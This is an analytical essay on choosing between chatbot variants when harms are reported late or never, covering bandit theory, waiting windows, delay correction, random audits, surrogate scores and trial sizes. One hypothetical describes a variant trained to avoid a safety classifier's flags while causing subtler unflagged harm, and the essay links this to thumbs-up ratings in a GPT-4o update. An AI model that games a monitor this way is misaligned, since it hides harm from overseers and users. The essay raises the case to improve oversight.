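When unreported harm is as large as the difference between two variants' true harm rates, it can be impossible to tell which variant is safer. Suppose variants A and B each have 1 reported harm per 1,000 interactions. In one case, B causes another 1 per 1,000 that nobody reports, and in the other case A does. The data are the same in both cases, so every selector causes at least 500 extra harms per million interactions in one of them. Han proves a general version of this argument, in which the cases differ only in which arm's permanently missing outcomes are successes.

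A stronger result covers cases just inside the boundary. For any number of rounds T, Han constructs two problems with two arms and a gap of 1/8. In both, the worse arm reports more than 7/8 of its outcomes immediately, yet every algorithm has a regret of at least T/32 in one of them. This bound is a quarter of the maximum regret, T/8, which results from always using the worse arm.

In these problems, slightly less than an eighth of each arm's outcomes are hidden. The hidden outcomes are all successes for the better arm and all failures for the worse one, and the arms swap roles between the two problems. The visible outcomes still favour the better arm, but only by about 0.00006 for a million rounds, while the average of a million outcomes would typically be off by 0.0005 through chance. A selector could detect that difference with more rounds, but Han's construction moves closer to the boundary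 as the number of rounds grows.

The T/32 figure is specific to a gap of 1/8, so it doesn't predict the result for harms of 1 or 2 in 1,000. Even at those rates, though, reports on a very large share of interactions do not guarantee a good choice. In the running example, the company could know the outcome of 99.9% of interactions with B and still choose wrongly if the missing 0.1% were all harms.

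Lancewicki and colleagues asked whether regret could be guaranteed to depend only on how long the worse arms take to report a fraction 1 − gap of their outcomes. Han largely settled the question by showing that such a guarantee is possible, up to logarithmic factors, for a fraction slightly above 1 − gap, but that no useful guarantee exists at 1 − gap itself.

### How the method performs

Han's experiment with selective confirmation is the closest published parallel to harm reports. It chooses among four programs that recognise handwritten digits. Every error is reported at once, but correct answers from the best program are reported either 5% of the time or never, depending on the setting. A second version applies the same rates to the two best programs. At 5%, the best program's accuracy among reported answers approaches 66.1%, which is lower than that of even the two weakest programs.

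After 65,536 rounds, Balanced Historical Optimism had 18.9% of the regret of an even split. A version of UCB that averages only the reported outcomes had 31% to 32% when the best program was affected. When the two best were affected, it did worse than an even split, with 133% to 168% of the regret. Hiding correct answers did not change the choices of Han's method, because the method already counted missing answers as correct.

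The same caution increases regret when it isn't needed. In four other reporting patterns, which left the averages correct in the long run, the simple UCB had 6% to 15% of the regret of an even split after 16,384 rounds, while Han's method had 39% to 41%. A company would therefore want to know what kind of under-reporting it faces before choosing an algorithm.

In the digit experiments, errors by the programs that the method had to reject were always reported eventually. Han also ran 59 artificial problems with a gap of 1/4. In 57 of them, at most 3/16 of the worse arms' outcomes went unreported, so the condition for success held. The other two were controls in which only successes were reported. Unreported failures made up half of the worse arms' outcomes, twice the gap. Han's method then counts every outcome as a success, so it can do no better than an even split. The experiments thus show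 that the method can cope when satisfied users don't report their outcomes, but not when nobody who is harmed reports it.

### Using another signal

Additional data can sometimes distinguish the two cases. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (2024) considers outcomes whose chance of being missing depends on their value, and uses a mediator, a second signal that depends on the model variant. For a chatbot, this might be an automatic flag on suspicious responses. The method assumes that, for a given variant and outcome, users are equally likely to answer a survey whether or not the response was flagged. If flags are more common among harmful interactions, a high proportion of flags among interactions with unanswered surveys indicates that many harmed users did not answer.

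This approach could work for a survey that some harmed and some unharmed users answer, but it fails if only harmed users ever respond. Comparing flagged with unflagged interactions then gives two equations for each variant, but there are three unknowns: the share of harms that users report, the number of harmless interactions with a flag, and the number without one. The assumption about flags could also fail. For example, if the company showed a warning next to each flagged answer, harmed users who saw it might be more likely to recognise the cause and complain.

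### When variants share information

So far, we have assumed that evidence about one variant can't be used to learn about another. A company with many variants might instead describe each by its settings, such as the system prompt or the strength of a safety filter, and estimate the effect of each setting across all of them. Bandit researchers call this a linear bandit if an arm's average loss is a weighted sum of its features. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, show that outcome-dependent delay worsens performance more when information is shared in this way.

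| What the delay depends on | Extra regret with separate arms | Extra regret in a linear bandit |
|---|---|---|
| The arm but not the loss | Longest average delay of any arm | Longest average delay of any arm |
| The loss | Longest average delay of any arm | √n × longest average delay of any arm |

Here n is the number of features, and the table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the penalty from delay can be ten times as large when the delay depends on the loss as when it depends only on the arm. This is because, when delay depends on the loss, a missing outcome also distorts the estimates for other arms, and by different amounts. The algorithm therefore needs separate optimistic and pessimistic estimates for each arm, and has to wait for a larger share of the outcomes before those estimates are reliable.

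Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the factor √n is unavoidable up to logarithms, but with an average delay of four million interactions, their proof would need roughly 700 features and 16 million variants. The result is therefore a warning about searching through a large space of settings and has little bearing on a choice between two variants. Their upper bound depends on the average delay, which is infinite if even a small share of outcomes never arrives, so the bound gives no protection against unreported harm.

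They also discuss a special case in which missing replies are informative. When a network sends data along different routes, the loss is the travel time, so a slow reply is a bad outcome. With separate arms, an algorithm can infer that a route with many missing replies is a poor one before any of them arrive. A company that receives no complaints about a variant can't judge it this way, because the variant could be safe, or it could be harming people who don't report it.

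## Which corrections restore consistency, and for which kind of harm?

A company that learns of harm only through complaints can wait a fixed time before judging each interaction, correct recent counts for reports still to come, check a random sample of interactions for harm, or judge variants by a signal that arrives sooner. Each method can make an adaptive selector consistent, but for a different quantity.

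| Correction | Where the selector settles | What the right ranking requires | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting window | The variant with the least harm reported within the window | Reports about each variant are about equally likely to arrive in time | Acute harm that users notice and report soon |
| Delay model | The variant with the least harm ever reported | The right delay distribution for each variant, and similar reporting probabilities | Harm that users report late but reliably |
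| Random audit | The variant with the least harm that the audit can find | Nearly complete follow-up | Unreported harm that a user or a record can reveal |
| Fast substitute | The variant with the best score on the substitute | A stable link between the score and later harm in every variant | Harm that shows in the conversation itself |

### A waiting window

With a window of, say, eight weeks, the company records the outcome of each interaction when the interaction is eight weeks old. The outcome is harmful if a report has arrived by then and harmless if not, and later reports don't change it. The selector ignores younger interactions, so its estimate for each variant is

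windowed harm rate = interactions reported within eight weeks / all interactions

where both counts include only interactions at least eight weeks old.

Every outcome now takes exactly eight weeks to reach the selector, whether or not it is harmful and whichever variant produced it. This satisfies the delay conditions that Arya and Yang list and one missing from their list, that the delay be independent of the outcome. At a million interactions a week, the number of known outcomes, Q_n, is n minus eight million, which grows in proportion to n. Their main condition therefore holds with a single cell and π_n = n^(−1/4). The selector is strongly consistent for a new reward, which is 1 if nobody reports harm within eight weeks and 0 if somebody does. This result for harm reports is derived from their theorem.

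The company has to hold early reports back from the selector until the window closes. If it entered each harm as it was reported but each harmless outcome only after eight weeks, the selector would have about 1,250 harms from B and only about 200,000 harmless outcomes ten weeks after launch, assuming 100,000 interactions a week and exponential reporting delays averaging four weeks. B's harm rate would appear to be 6.2 per 1,000, when the true rate is 2. Staff can still withdraw a variant after an early report of a death, as long as the selector's figures follow the fixed schedule.

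A window also makes the reward change when reporting changes. If a news story in July doubled the share of harms that users report in time, and A had most of the traffic in July, A's windowed rate would rise more than B's. The company can correct for this as in the earlier flu example, by dividing each period's counts by the logged assignment probabilities.

A longer window captures more harm but delays the evidence. The table assumes that users eventually report every harm. In its middle columns, reports about both variants take four weeks on average, and in the last column, reports about B take longer.

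| Window | Share of harms captured | A's windowed rate per 1,000 | B's windowed rate per 1,000 | Average delay of B's reports beyond which B looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 63% | 0.63 | 1.26 | 10.5 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 86% | 0.86 | 1.73 | 14.1 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 95% | 0.95 | 1.90 | 18.6 weeks |

Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, prove that a window can preserve the ranking of the arms. Their algorithm records no purchase if none has arrived within m rounds. Its estimates approach the true values multiplied by τ_m, the share of delays no longer than m. All the arms share the same delay distribution, so this factor does not change their order, and the algorithm does not need τ_m as an input. Losing the late purchases slows learning. Their upper bound on regret grows in proportion to 1/τ_m, and their lower bound,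 for separate arms, in proportion to 1/√τ_m. They suspect that the upper bound is loose. If the average delay is known, they suggest a window twice that length, which captures at least half of the purchases whatever the delay distribution.

When the variants have different delays, the factor no longer cancels. B looks safer than A if

share of B's harms captured < (A's harm rate / B's harm rate) × share of A's harms captured

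In the running example, B looks safer than A if the window captures less than half as large a share of B's harms as of A's. This could happen if B ran in a partner's product and the partner held every complaint for six weeks before passing it on. An eight-week window would then capture only 39% of B's harms, and B's windowed rate would be 0.79 per 1,000, below A's 0.86. With a twelve-week window, B's rate would be 1.55 and A's 0.95, which is the right order. When the difference in harm is smaller, a shorter delay can reverse the order. If B were only 10% more harmful than A, an eight-week window would reverse it once B's reports took 5.2 weeks on average instead of four.

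Vaccine safety monitoring suggests that a window suits harms that appear soon after exposure. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviews rapid cycle analysis, in which researchers repeatedly test incoming medical data for side effects. It found no use of the method for products other than vaccines. One reason it gives is that reactions to vaccines, such as anaphylaxis, tend to come soon after the injection and within a fairly well-defined period, whereas kidney damage or cancer may take months or years. By the same reasoning, a window could work for harm from a chatbot's advice to take a double dose of a medicine tonight, but it would work much less well for emotional dependence that grows over months.

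### Modelling the delay

A company can use recent interactions before the window closes if it knows how quickly reports arrive. It then counts each interaction only in proportion to the chance that a report would have arrived by now:

estimated harm rate = reports so far / sum of τ(age) over all interactions

where τ(age) is the share of eventual reports that arrive by that age. Vernade and colleagues use this estimator in their 2017 work on online purchases, and show that it is unbiased given the arms chosen.

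Two weeks after launching B, with steady traffic, the company has 85 reports from 200,000 interactions. If reporting delays are exponential with a mean of four weeks, it should expect 21.3% of reports to have arrived, so the 200,000 interactions count as about 42,600. Dividing 85 by 42,600 gives 2.0 per 1,000, which is B's true rate. The correction also works when B's traffic is doubling every week, because it weights each interaction by the probability that a report would have arrived by that interaction's current age.

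The adaptive algorithm also has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Vernade and colleagues widen the margin around an arm's estimate when many of its outcomes have not yet arrived. They recommend a version based on the Poisson distribution for purchase rates below 1%, because it learns much faster than the standard version of UCB. The harm rates here are also below 1%.

In the long run, a delay model has little advantage over a window that discards recent interactions. Vernade and colleagues prove that if reports more than m rounds late are lost, no algorithm can eventually learn faster than one that discards the last m interactions. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, with an average delay of 500 and a window of 1,000, the delay-corrected algorithms did much better early on, while the discarding algorithms lost reward at a constant rate until the first window had passed.

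Clinical trials of new drugs face the same choice. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* gives the example of a trial that enrols one patient a week and follows each for 28 days. When the fifth patient arrives, the outcomes of three of the first four may still be unknown. Suspending enrolment prolongs the trial, while ignoring late side effects can lead to choosing a harmful dose. *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* instead uses a weighted likelihood to include patients with partial follow-up, and bases the final recommendation on complete observations.

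The simplest weight is the share of the window a patient has completed, but a company would need to check that it matches the actual reporting delays. Two weeks into an eight-week window, this weight is 25%. But if delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of four weeks, 46% of the reports due within the window would already have arrived. The estimated harm rate would then be almost twice as high as it should be, and a safe new variant could look dangerous.

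The shape of the delay distribution also matters long after exposure. Vernade and colleagues cite data from the advertising company Criteo, in which 35% of purchases came within an hour of the advertisement but about 13% came after more than two weeks. An exponential curve fitted to the first figure alone would predict virtually no purchases after two weeks. However, the original study found an exponential distribution fitted reasonably well, especially within groups of similar customers. A company should likewise fit separate delay distributions for different kinds of harm, such as medical and coding harms.

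Even a perfect delay model counts only harms that users eventually report. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* estimates how many people fell ill on each recent day, including those whose case reports have not arrived. It has to set a maximum delay because the model is not identifiable without one, and its predicted total includes only cases that are eventually reported. Abraham and colleagues combined a delay correction for AI incidents with adjustments for how widely people used the systems and for media attention. They still judged such models inadequate for determining risk and described their results as patterns of reporting, not true incident rates.

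### A new variant has no delay history

Vernade and colleagues assume that the delay distribution is known and is the same for every arm, and they suggest estimating it from past data. A new variant has no past data, and its first reports make the delays look too short. Four weeks after launch on steady traffic, the company has 294 reports about B, with an average delay of only 1.1 weeks. The true average is four weeks, but no report can yet have taken longer than four weeks, and few interactions are old enough to have produced a slow one. If the company assumed an average delay of 1.1 weeks, it would conclude that 73% of reports had arrived when only 37% had, and its corrected rate for B would be 1.0 per 1,000, the same as A's.

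Epidemiologists reduce this bias by sorting reports by event date and reporting delay. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. The method estimates how many reports arrive on the second day compared with the first, using only dates for which both days have passed. It then does the same for each longer delay, assuming that delays stay constant over time. If four cases have arrived and an estimated 40% of cases are reported by this point, the estimated final total is 4/0.40 = 10.

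This method still cannot show how many reports about a four-week-old variant will take five weeks to arrive, so the company would have to use A's curve for the longer delays. Suppose it assumed A's average delay of four weeks when B's was really 12. At week 2, B's corrected rate would be 0.74 per 1,000, so B would look safer than A. After six months the corrected rate would be 1.40, which is still too low but would correctly rank A as safer.

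Johnson and colleagues tested borrowing, which uses delay and uncertainty estimates from pooled national data when a group has few cases of its own, on German COVID-19 hospitalisations. Borrowing raised the overall error score by 14% and multiplied it by 2.28 for children under five, the group with the fewest cases. The children's reports took 3.7 days on average, against 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59, so the national delays made the method predict too many further cases for the children. At best, borrowing improved an age group's score by 1%. The delays in these two groups, both in one country, differed by about two days. A new model variant might change delays by more, because it could affect how long users take to recognise a harm.

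Borrowing is safer when the delay comes from an administrative system that does not depend on the product. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) linked vaccination records to national health insurance claims and compared the number of side effects after vaccination with the number expected from 2018 and 2019 rates. Because recent claims were incomplete, they multiplied the expected number by the share of claims expected to have arrived by then. They could take that share from 2019 and early 2020 because the billing system predated the vaccines.

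In a retrospective test covering more than 43 million people, their method would have signalled anaphylaxis by 30 April 2021 and myocarditis by 30 September 2021, both before the Korean authorities acted. It gave no signal for heart attacks, or for colonic diverticulitis, which they had included as a check because vaccines should not affect it. Where two periods gave different claim delays, they used the shorter delays, which raises the expected count and reduces false alarms but can postpone a true one. A chatbot company could similarly borrow an estimate of how long its own staff take to process a complaint, but it could not safely borrow one of how long users take to realise that an answer was wrong.

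### Random audits

To measure harms that nobody reports, a company has to look for them. In a random audit, it selects each interaction with a known probability a, whether or not anyone complains, and finds out what happened to the user. No published bandit theorem appears to cover such audits, so the results below are derivations.

For a variant with N interactions whose follow-up period has ended, the inverse-probability estimate is

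estimated harm rate = (1/N) × sum of (harm / a) over the audited interactions

where harm is 1 if the audit finds that the user came to harm and 0 if not. A harmful interaction adds 1/a to the sum with probability a and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. The expected total is therefore the number of harmful interactions, including the unreported ones. The probability may differ between interactions as long as the company logs it. For example, the company could audit 1% of the interactions with the favoured variant and 10% of those with the other, which supplies fewer.

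It is more efficient to count every reported harm and audit only the silent interactions:

estimated harms = reported harms + (unreported harms found / a)

This estimate distinguishes the two worlds described earlier, in which reports about B are identical but its true harm rate is either 2 or 0.2 per 1,000. For a million interactions with each variant, the table shows what an audit of 1% of the silent ones would find on average.

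| | A, either world | B, World 1 | B, World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported harms | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Unreported harms | 700 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Unreported harms that the audit finds | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Estimated harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The earlier proof that no selector could succeed in both worlds no longer applies, because the data now differ between the two worlds. The audit also measures each variant's reporting probability, which is 30% for A and either 10% or 100% for B, depending on the world.

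Arya and Yang's theorem applies if the selector uses only audited outcomes and receives each one at the end of a fixed follow-up period. The theorem allows for outcomes that never arrive, so unaudited interactions can be treated that way. Because audits are drawn at random, arrival is independent of the variant, the context and the outcome. With a single cell and the n^(−1/4) exploration schedule, a 1% audit is therefore enough for consistency, as in the earlier example where only 1% of outcomes arrived. The selector remains consistent even if the audit probability shrinks on the same schedule. The number of audits needed to tell two variants apart in practice is a separate question of sample size.

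### What an audit can miss

An auditor who reads only the transcript can see that B recommended a dangerous combination of medicines, but not whether the user took them. The transcript may also look harmless when the harm was severe, for example if the user left out an allergy or if plausible code failed a month after the user installed it. For these harms, the company has to contact the user.

It is better to ask users about events, such as a hospital stay or a financial loss, than to ask whether the chatbot harmed them. The second question would miss users who never connected the harm to the chatbot, and a persuasive variant might leave more of them unaware. When the answers about events are compared between variants, random assignment keeps unrelated events from favouring either one, as it does with complaints.

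Even a small share of missing answers is a serious problem. Suppose the company audits 10,000 users of a variant, 500 do not respond, and 10 of the others report harm. The true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 1 per 1,000, if none of the 500 were harmed, to 51 per 1,000, if all of them were. That range is too wide to distinguish a rate of 1 per 1,000 from a rate of 2 per 1,000. As in the earlier survey example, harmed users may be less likely to answer.

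One remedy is for the company to pick 100 of the 500 at random, try much harder to reach them, and count each of them five times. This works only if it reaches nearly all of the 100. As a further check, the company could ask about an event the chatbot could not have caused, much as diverticulitis was used in the Korean study. If users of B reported more of these events too, the follow-up would probably differ between the groups.

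Researchers can use existing records to detect harm without needing users to respond. The Korean researchers used insurance claims, which recorded the care people received, so they did not rely on patients or doctors to volunteer reports. According to BMJ Group, an editorial published with the study of late medical device reports likewise describes active surveillance using data from routine health encounters as essential, and the existing database of reports as a useful addition. A chatbot company normally has no access to such records, but it could ask users for consent to link theirs before it assigns them a variant, so that the variant could not affect who agrees. The comparison would then be fair among those users, although they might differ from everyone else.

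Some harms would escape all of these methods. If someone uses a variant to write a convincing fraudulent message, the victim is not a user and so appears in no sample of users. Gradual harms, such as losing the habit of checking facts, may have no date and no record. So even a selector with complete audit data would be consistent only for the harms the audit covers.

### Fast substitutes for harm

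Audits are slow because the company has to wait for the harm to happen. A rating or an automated safety score is available within seconds, and the selector can use it in place of the final outcome if it predicts harm equally well for every variant. The standard criterion for such a substitute, or surrogate, is

P(harm | score, context, variant) = P(harm | score, context)

Under this criterion, two users in the same context whose conversations received the same score have the same risk of harm, whichever variant they used. The statistician Ross Prentice set it out for clinical trials in 1989, and *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) draws on it for bandits. A selector needs only the weaker condition that, in each context, the variant with the better average score is the safer one.

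Suppose an automated classifier flags 5% of A's answers, one in 50 flagged answers leads to harm, and unflagged answers cause none. A's harm rate is then 1 per 1,000 answers. The company trained B to avoid flags, so the classifier flags only 2.5% of B's answers, but B also makes subtler errors that the classifier misses. If the company applied A's ratio of harms to flags, it would predict 0.5 harms per 1,000 answers for B. If the unflagged errors cause another 1.5 per 1,000, the true rate is 2 per 1,000. The selector would move users to B, and collecting more flags would only reinforce the mistake. The thumbs ratings used in the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

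Research on bandits with intermediate signals, such as *Delayed Bandits*, relies on a similar condition. *Impatient Bandits*, a 2023 method that Lee and colleagues cite, combines partial and complete outcomes in a model that predicts the long-term reward. It can therefore learn from users whose follow-up is unfinished, but it still requires complete outcomes for some users.

Sridhar and colleagues model an imperfect surrogate as the true expected reward plus a fixed bias for each arm and bounded noise. One of their algorithms pools surrogate and true rewards. It learns faster when the surrogate is accurate but can do badly when the surrogate is noisy. A second algorithm runs this pooled learner alongside one that uses only true rewards, and shifts weight to whichever predicts better. Its regret is roughly that of the better learner. This protection would work for harm only if true outcomes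 kept arriving, so a company would need audits to supply them.

### A protocol for checking the substitute

Lee and colleagues at the online marketplace Thumbtack propose a series of checks for companies that train a bandit on a fast signal because the outcome they want arrives weeks later. They developed the checks for marketing messages, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of how they apply to harm.

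| Step | What the protocol checks | Question for model variants |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether arms with higher average scores also have better average final outcomes | Do variants with better scores cause less harm? |
| Choice of method | Whether a contextual bandit beats a single best arm and a bandit without context | Does the safest variant depend on the user or the request? |
| Learnability | Whether the score differs between arms, and how often it carries a signal | How many conversations produce a flag or a rating? |
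| Estimation | Whether confidence intervals allow for how little of the logged data matches a new policy | Is the apparent difference larger than the uncertainty? |
| Delay | How long the score and the final outcome take to arrive | How long must the company follow users up? |

The alignment check tests for the surrogate paradox, in which a score predicts the outcome well for individuals but ranks the arms backwards. Lee and colleagues built an artificial example in which scores and outcomes had a correlation of 0.77 across individuals but −1 across the arms' averages. A policy that maximised the score did 50% worse than choosing an arm at random.

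They also produced the paradox with public data on forest types, using a classifier's confidence as the score. As they gave rare types more weight in training, the policy that followed the score went from 50% better than the best single arm to 83% worse. At the strongest weighting, the correlation between arm averages was −0.82, so the check clearly detected the problem. But at the middle weighting, the policy was 27% worse than the best arm even though the correlation was positive, at 0.21. A positive correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a score is safe to use.

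In a real test with about five versions of a push notification, the same-day signal that Thumbtack used as its reward had a correlation of about −0.8 with 30-day outcomes across versions. With so few versions, this is only suggestive. A later deployment used a reward chosen with the protocol and sent 10% of messages at random. Data from that random share showed that a one-day reward would have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days, which supports the earlier warning. But the deployment produced no overall business gain, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the messages being too similar. They did not randomise users between the old and new rewards, which would have been the decisive test.

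The protocol has two weaknesses when the final outcome is harm. With only two variants, the correlation between their averages is 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so the company would have to include earlier variants to learn whether the score is reliable. The company also has to know the final outcome for each arm. Thumbtack can count purchases or bookings, but a chatbot company that used reported harms would be checking its score against data with the same under-reporting, so it would need audited outcomes to validate the score.

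The company can also use the audit to correct the score directly. Lee and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which adds a correction from observed outcomes to a model's predictions. Applied to audits, it becomes

estimated harm rate = average predicted harm + (1/N) × sum of ((harm − predicted harm) / a) over the audited interactions

Suppose a classifier predicts 1.2 harms per 1,000 for A and 0.5 for B, which is the wrong order. The audit shows that these predictions are on average 0.2 too high for A and 1.5 too low for B, so the corrected rates are 1.0 and 2.0. Because the company knows the audit probability, the estimate is right on average even if the classifier is poor, though a good classifier makes it more precise.

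Relying on a prediction model alone can produce a narrow confidence interval that misses the true value. Lee and colleagues compared estimators on about 10,000 real recommendations from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, where the true click rate for the policy they were evaluating was 0.42%. The estimate based only on a prediction model had a 95% confidence interval from 0.438% to 0.474%, entirely above the true rate. The intervals from inverse-probability and doubly robust estimates included the true rate, but they were about 0.8 percentage points wide, nearly twice the click rate.

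## How many people must be exposed, and does the answer come in time?

Even a company that measures harm without bias needs many users to tell two variants apart. For a test with two equal groups, Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, give the standard formula:

users per variant = (z_1 + z_2)² × 2s² / d²

Here d is the difference the company wants to detect and s² is the variance of a single outcome. With z_1 = 1.96, the test declares a difference 5% of the time when there is none (5% significance). With z_2 = 0.84, it detects a true difference of size d 80% of the time (80% power). When the outcome is harm or no harm, 2s² becomes p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the harm rates. For 1 and 2 harms per 1,000, this gives

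7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 users per variant

Such a trial would produce about 24 harms from A and 47 from B. If users reported only 10% of harms, equally for both variants, the company would still need about 70 reports in total, but it would need about 235,000 users per variant to get them. That is ten times as many users, so the trial would also cause about ten times as many harms.

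| Share of harms reported | Users per variant | Extra harms from B during the trial | Recruitment at 1 million interactions a week | Recruitment at 100,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23,500 | 24 | 8 hours | 3 days |
| 10% | 235,000 | 235 | 3 days | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 2.35 million | 2,350 | 5 weeks | 47 weeks |

A smaller difference also takes more users to detect. If B were only 10% more harmful than A, the company would need about 1.65 million users per variant, even if every harm were reported.

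Audits also need a large enough sample. Suppose again that users report 30% of A's harms and 10% of B's, and the company audits a random share of the silent interactions. It then has to follow up about 20,000 users of each variant, whatever share it audits. If it audits 1%, two million people must use each variant, and B causes about 2,000 extra harms. Auditing 10% reduces this to 200,000 people per variant and about 200 extra harms, so it is much safer to run a smaller trial and audit a larger share of it.

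### The cost of exploring for ever

An adaptive selector spreads its exposure over time. Arya and Yang show that, after the starting phase, the expected number of exploratory assignments is the sum of the exploration probabilities. For two variants and π_n = n^(−1/4), that sum is about (4/3) × n^(3/4). If the selector correctly favours A throughout, this gives the earlier figures of 42,000 assignments and 42 extra harms in the first million interactions. At a million interactions a week, the selector would cause about 820 extra harms in its first year and 560 in its second, as the average share of users it assigns to B falls from 1.6% to 1.1%.

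The company loses the guarantee if it ever ends this exposure. If it stopped exploring after a million interactions, the evidence might favour B at that point, and the selector might then never return to A. Strong consistency requires the right choice with probability 1, so the exploration probabilities must sum to infinity. Total extra harm is that sum multiplied by the gap, so it also grows without limit, even as the share of users exposed shrinks towards zero.

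A schedule can satisfy this requirement and still explore too slowly to be useful. With π_n = 1/n and prompt outcomes, the selector would explore only about 14 times in the first million interactions. To match the evidence from the trial of 23,500 users per variant, it would need about 16,000 outcomes from B, fewer than in the trial because it would have so many from A. The number of interactions needed to collect them would be about 6,800 digits long. The n^(−1/4) schedule would collect them in about 280,000 interactions.

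Better algorithms explore less once the answer is clear. Qin and Russo cite a classic result by Lai and Robbins that the best methods use each worse arm a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of n. For A and B, that limiting rate implies about 48,000 uses of B in 100 million interactions, compared with 1.3 million on the n^(−1/4) schedule. This is a long-run rate, not a forecast, and even these methods never stop using B entirely.

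Late outcomes lead to more harm at the start. Arya and Yang's selector begins by using the variants in turn. With an eight-week waiting window and a million interactions a week, this phase would last eight million interactions. Half would go to B, causing 4,000 extra harms before the selector made its first choice. If the company instead gave B 1% of traffic for those eight weeks, B would cause about 80 extra harms. Reducing B's share in this way changes only a finite starting phase, so it does not affect the limit.

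### Recruitment plus delay

The time to an answer is the time needed to recruit the users plus the time needed to learn their outcomes. In *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of two-arm...*, Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023) use this sum for clinical trials that check their results at planned stages and can stop early. They also count the "pipeline" participants, who join while the researchers wait for earlier outcomes. In one of their examples, the first check needs the one-year outcomes of 66 patients. By the time those outcomes are known, the trial has recruited another 96 patients, who took part needlessly if it then stops.

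A popular chatbot is an extreme case because it can recruit users much faster than harm reports arrive. Suppose users report 10% of harms, and 86% of those reports arrive within an eight-week window. The company needs about 272,000 users per variant. At a million interactions a week, it recruits them in half a week and has its answer after eight and a half weeks. B causes about 270 extra harms in the trial. If the company kept splitting traffic evenly while it waited, B would cause another 4,000.

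The company can avoid those harms by giving everyone the old variant, A, during the wait. Pausing recruitment would delay a clinical trial, but the company has already recruited everyone it needs. However, the wait is only harmless if the old variant is safer. If the new variant caused 1 harm per 1,000 and the old one caused 2, eight weeks on the old one would cause 8,000 avoidable harms. Keeping the even split would limit the loss to 4,000, whichever variant is more harmful. To justify giving everyone the old variant, the company therefore needs some reason, from testing before launch, to think that the new variant is more likely to be worse, or that its worst possible harms are more severe.

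A company may also have to choose the size of its trial without knowing how common harm is. Trial statisticians sometimes start with a guess and revise it from the pooled outcomes, without looking at which treatment each patient received. Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of sample size re-estimation*, describe a trial of the drug mepolizumab that planned to revise its size after 60 patients. Each outcome took 32 weeks. At the trial's average pace, about 48 more patients would have joined during the wait, bringing the total to about 108, above the revised target of 100. A company could avoid overshooting by pausing exposure to the new variant until it had revised its target, but every extra round would add another full delay.

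### Does a variant last long enough?

Developers can use some models for more than a year. Anthropic retired the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to its list of deprecated models. A model is the newest of its kind for a much shorter time. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are 12 and 10 weeks apart, and those for the five Opus models from 4.6 to 5.5 are 6 to 10 weeks apart, which suggests that the models launched at similar intervals.

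The table shows how many users could benefit from the eight-and-a-half-week trial if the variant were replaced after each of these periods, assuming a million interactions a week.

| Period | Length | Interactions left after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Between changes to OpenAI's Instant models in early 2026 | 3.5 weeks on average | None |
| Between Opus models | 6 to 10 weeks | 0 to 1.5 million |
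| Between Fable models | 10 to 12 weeks | 1.5 to 3.5 million |
| Sonnet 4.5, from version date to retirement | 61 weeks | 52 million |
| GPT-5, from version date to shutdown | 70 weeks | 62 million |

The last two figures are too high if users leave a model once a newer one appears. If 1.5 million interactions were left, choosing A instead of B would prevent 1,500 harms, so the trial could still be worthwhile despite its 270 extra harms. If no interactions were left, the trial would expose people to B without helping anyone choose between the two.

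Arya and Yang's guarantee holds in the limit for one fixed set of variants, so it would start again with each new set. If a company replaced both variants every ten million interactions and restarted the n^(−1/4) schedule each time, exploration would take about 2.4% of traffic in every generation, and that share would never fall towards zero.

Some bandit research does model arms that disappear. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* (2019) recommends concentrating on arms with a long life left, because there is less time to use what one learns about the others. With an eight-week window, what the company learns from a variant's last eight weeks comes too late to affect how it uses that variant. Those eight weeks are 80% of the life of a variant that lasts ten weeks.

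*Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) studies a setting in which new arms arrive every round, each arm lasts a fixed number of rounds, and the learner makes many choices per round. It analyses how quickly the loss shrinks as the number of choices per round grows, rather than the number of rounds. This setting describes a large company better than a single endless comparison does. But more users cannot shorten a delay, so if harm reports take longer than an arm's lifetime, the answer will come too late however many users there are.

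### What a successor can inherit

The reports that arrive too late for B may still help with its successor. How much they help depends on how similar the two are. Suppose the company knows B's harm rate exactly, and expects its successor's rate to differ from it with a standard deviation of τ. By the usual formula for combining normal estimates, that knowledge is worth

s² / τ² interactions with the successor

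where s² is again the variance of a single outcome, about 0.002 for B. If τ is 0.5 per 1,000, perfect knowledge of B is worth only about 8,000 interactions, a third of one arm of the basic trial. If τ is 0.1 per 1,000, it is worth about 200,000. The company can estimate τ only by measuring the harm rates of several past variants, so its first few comparisons will have little to borrow from.

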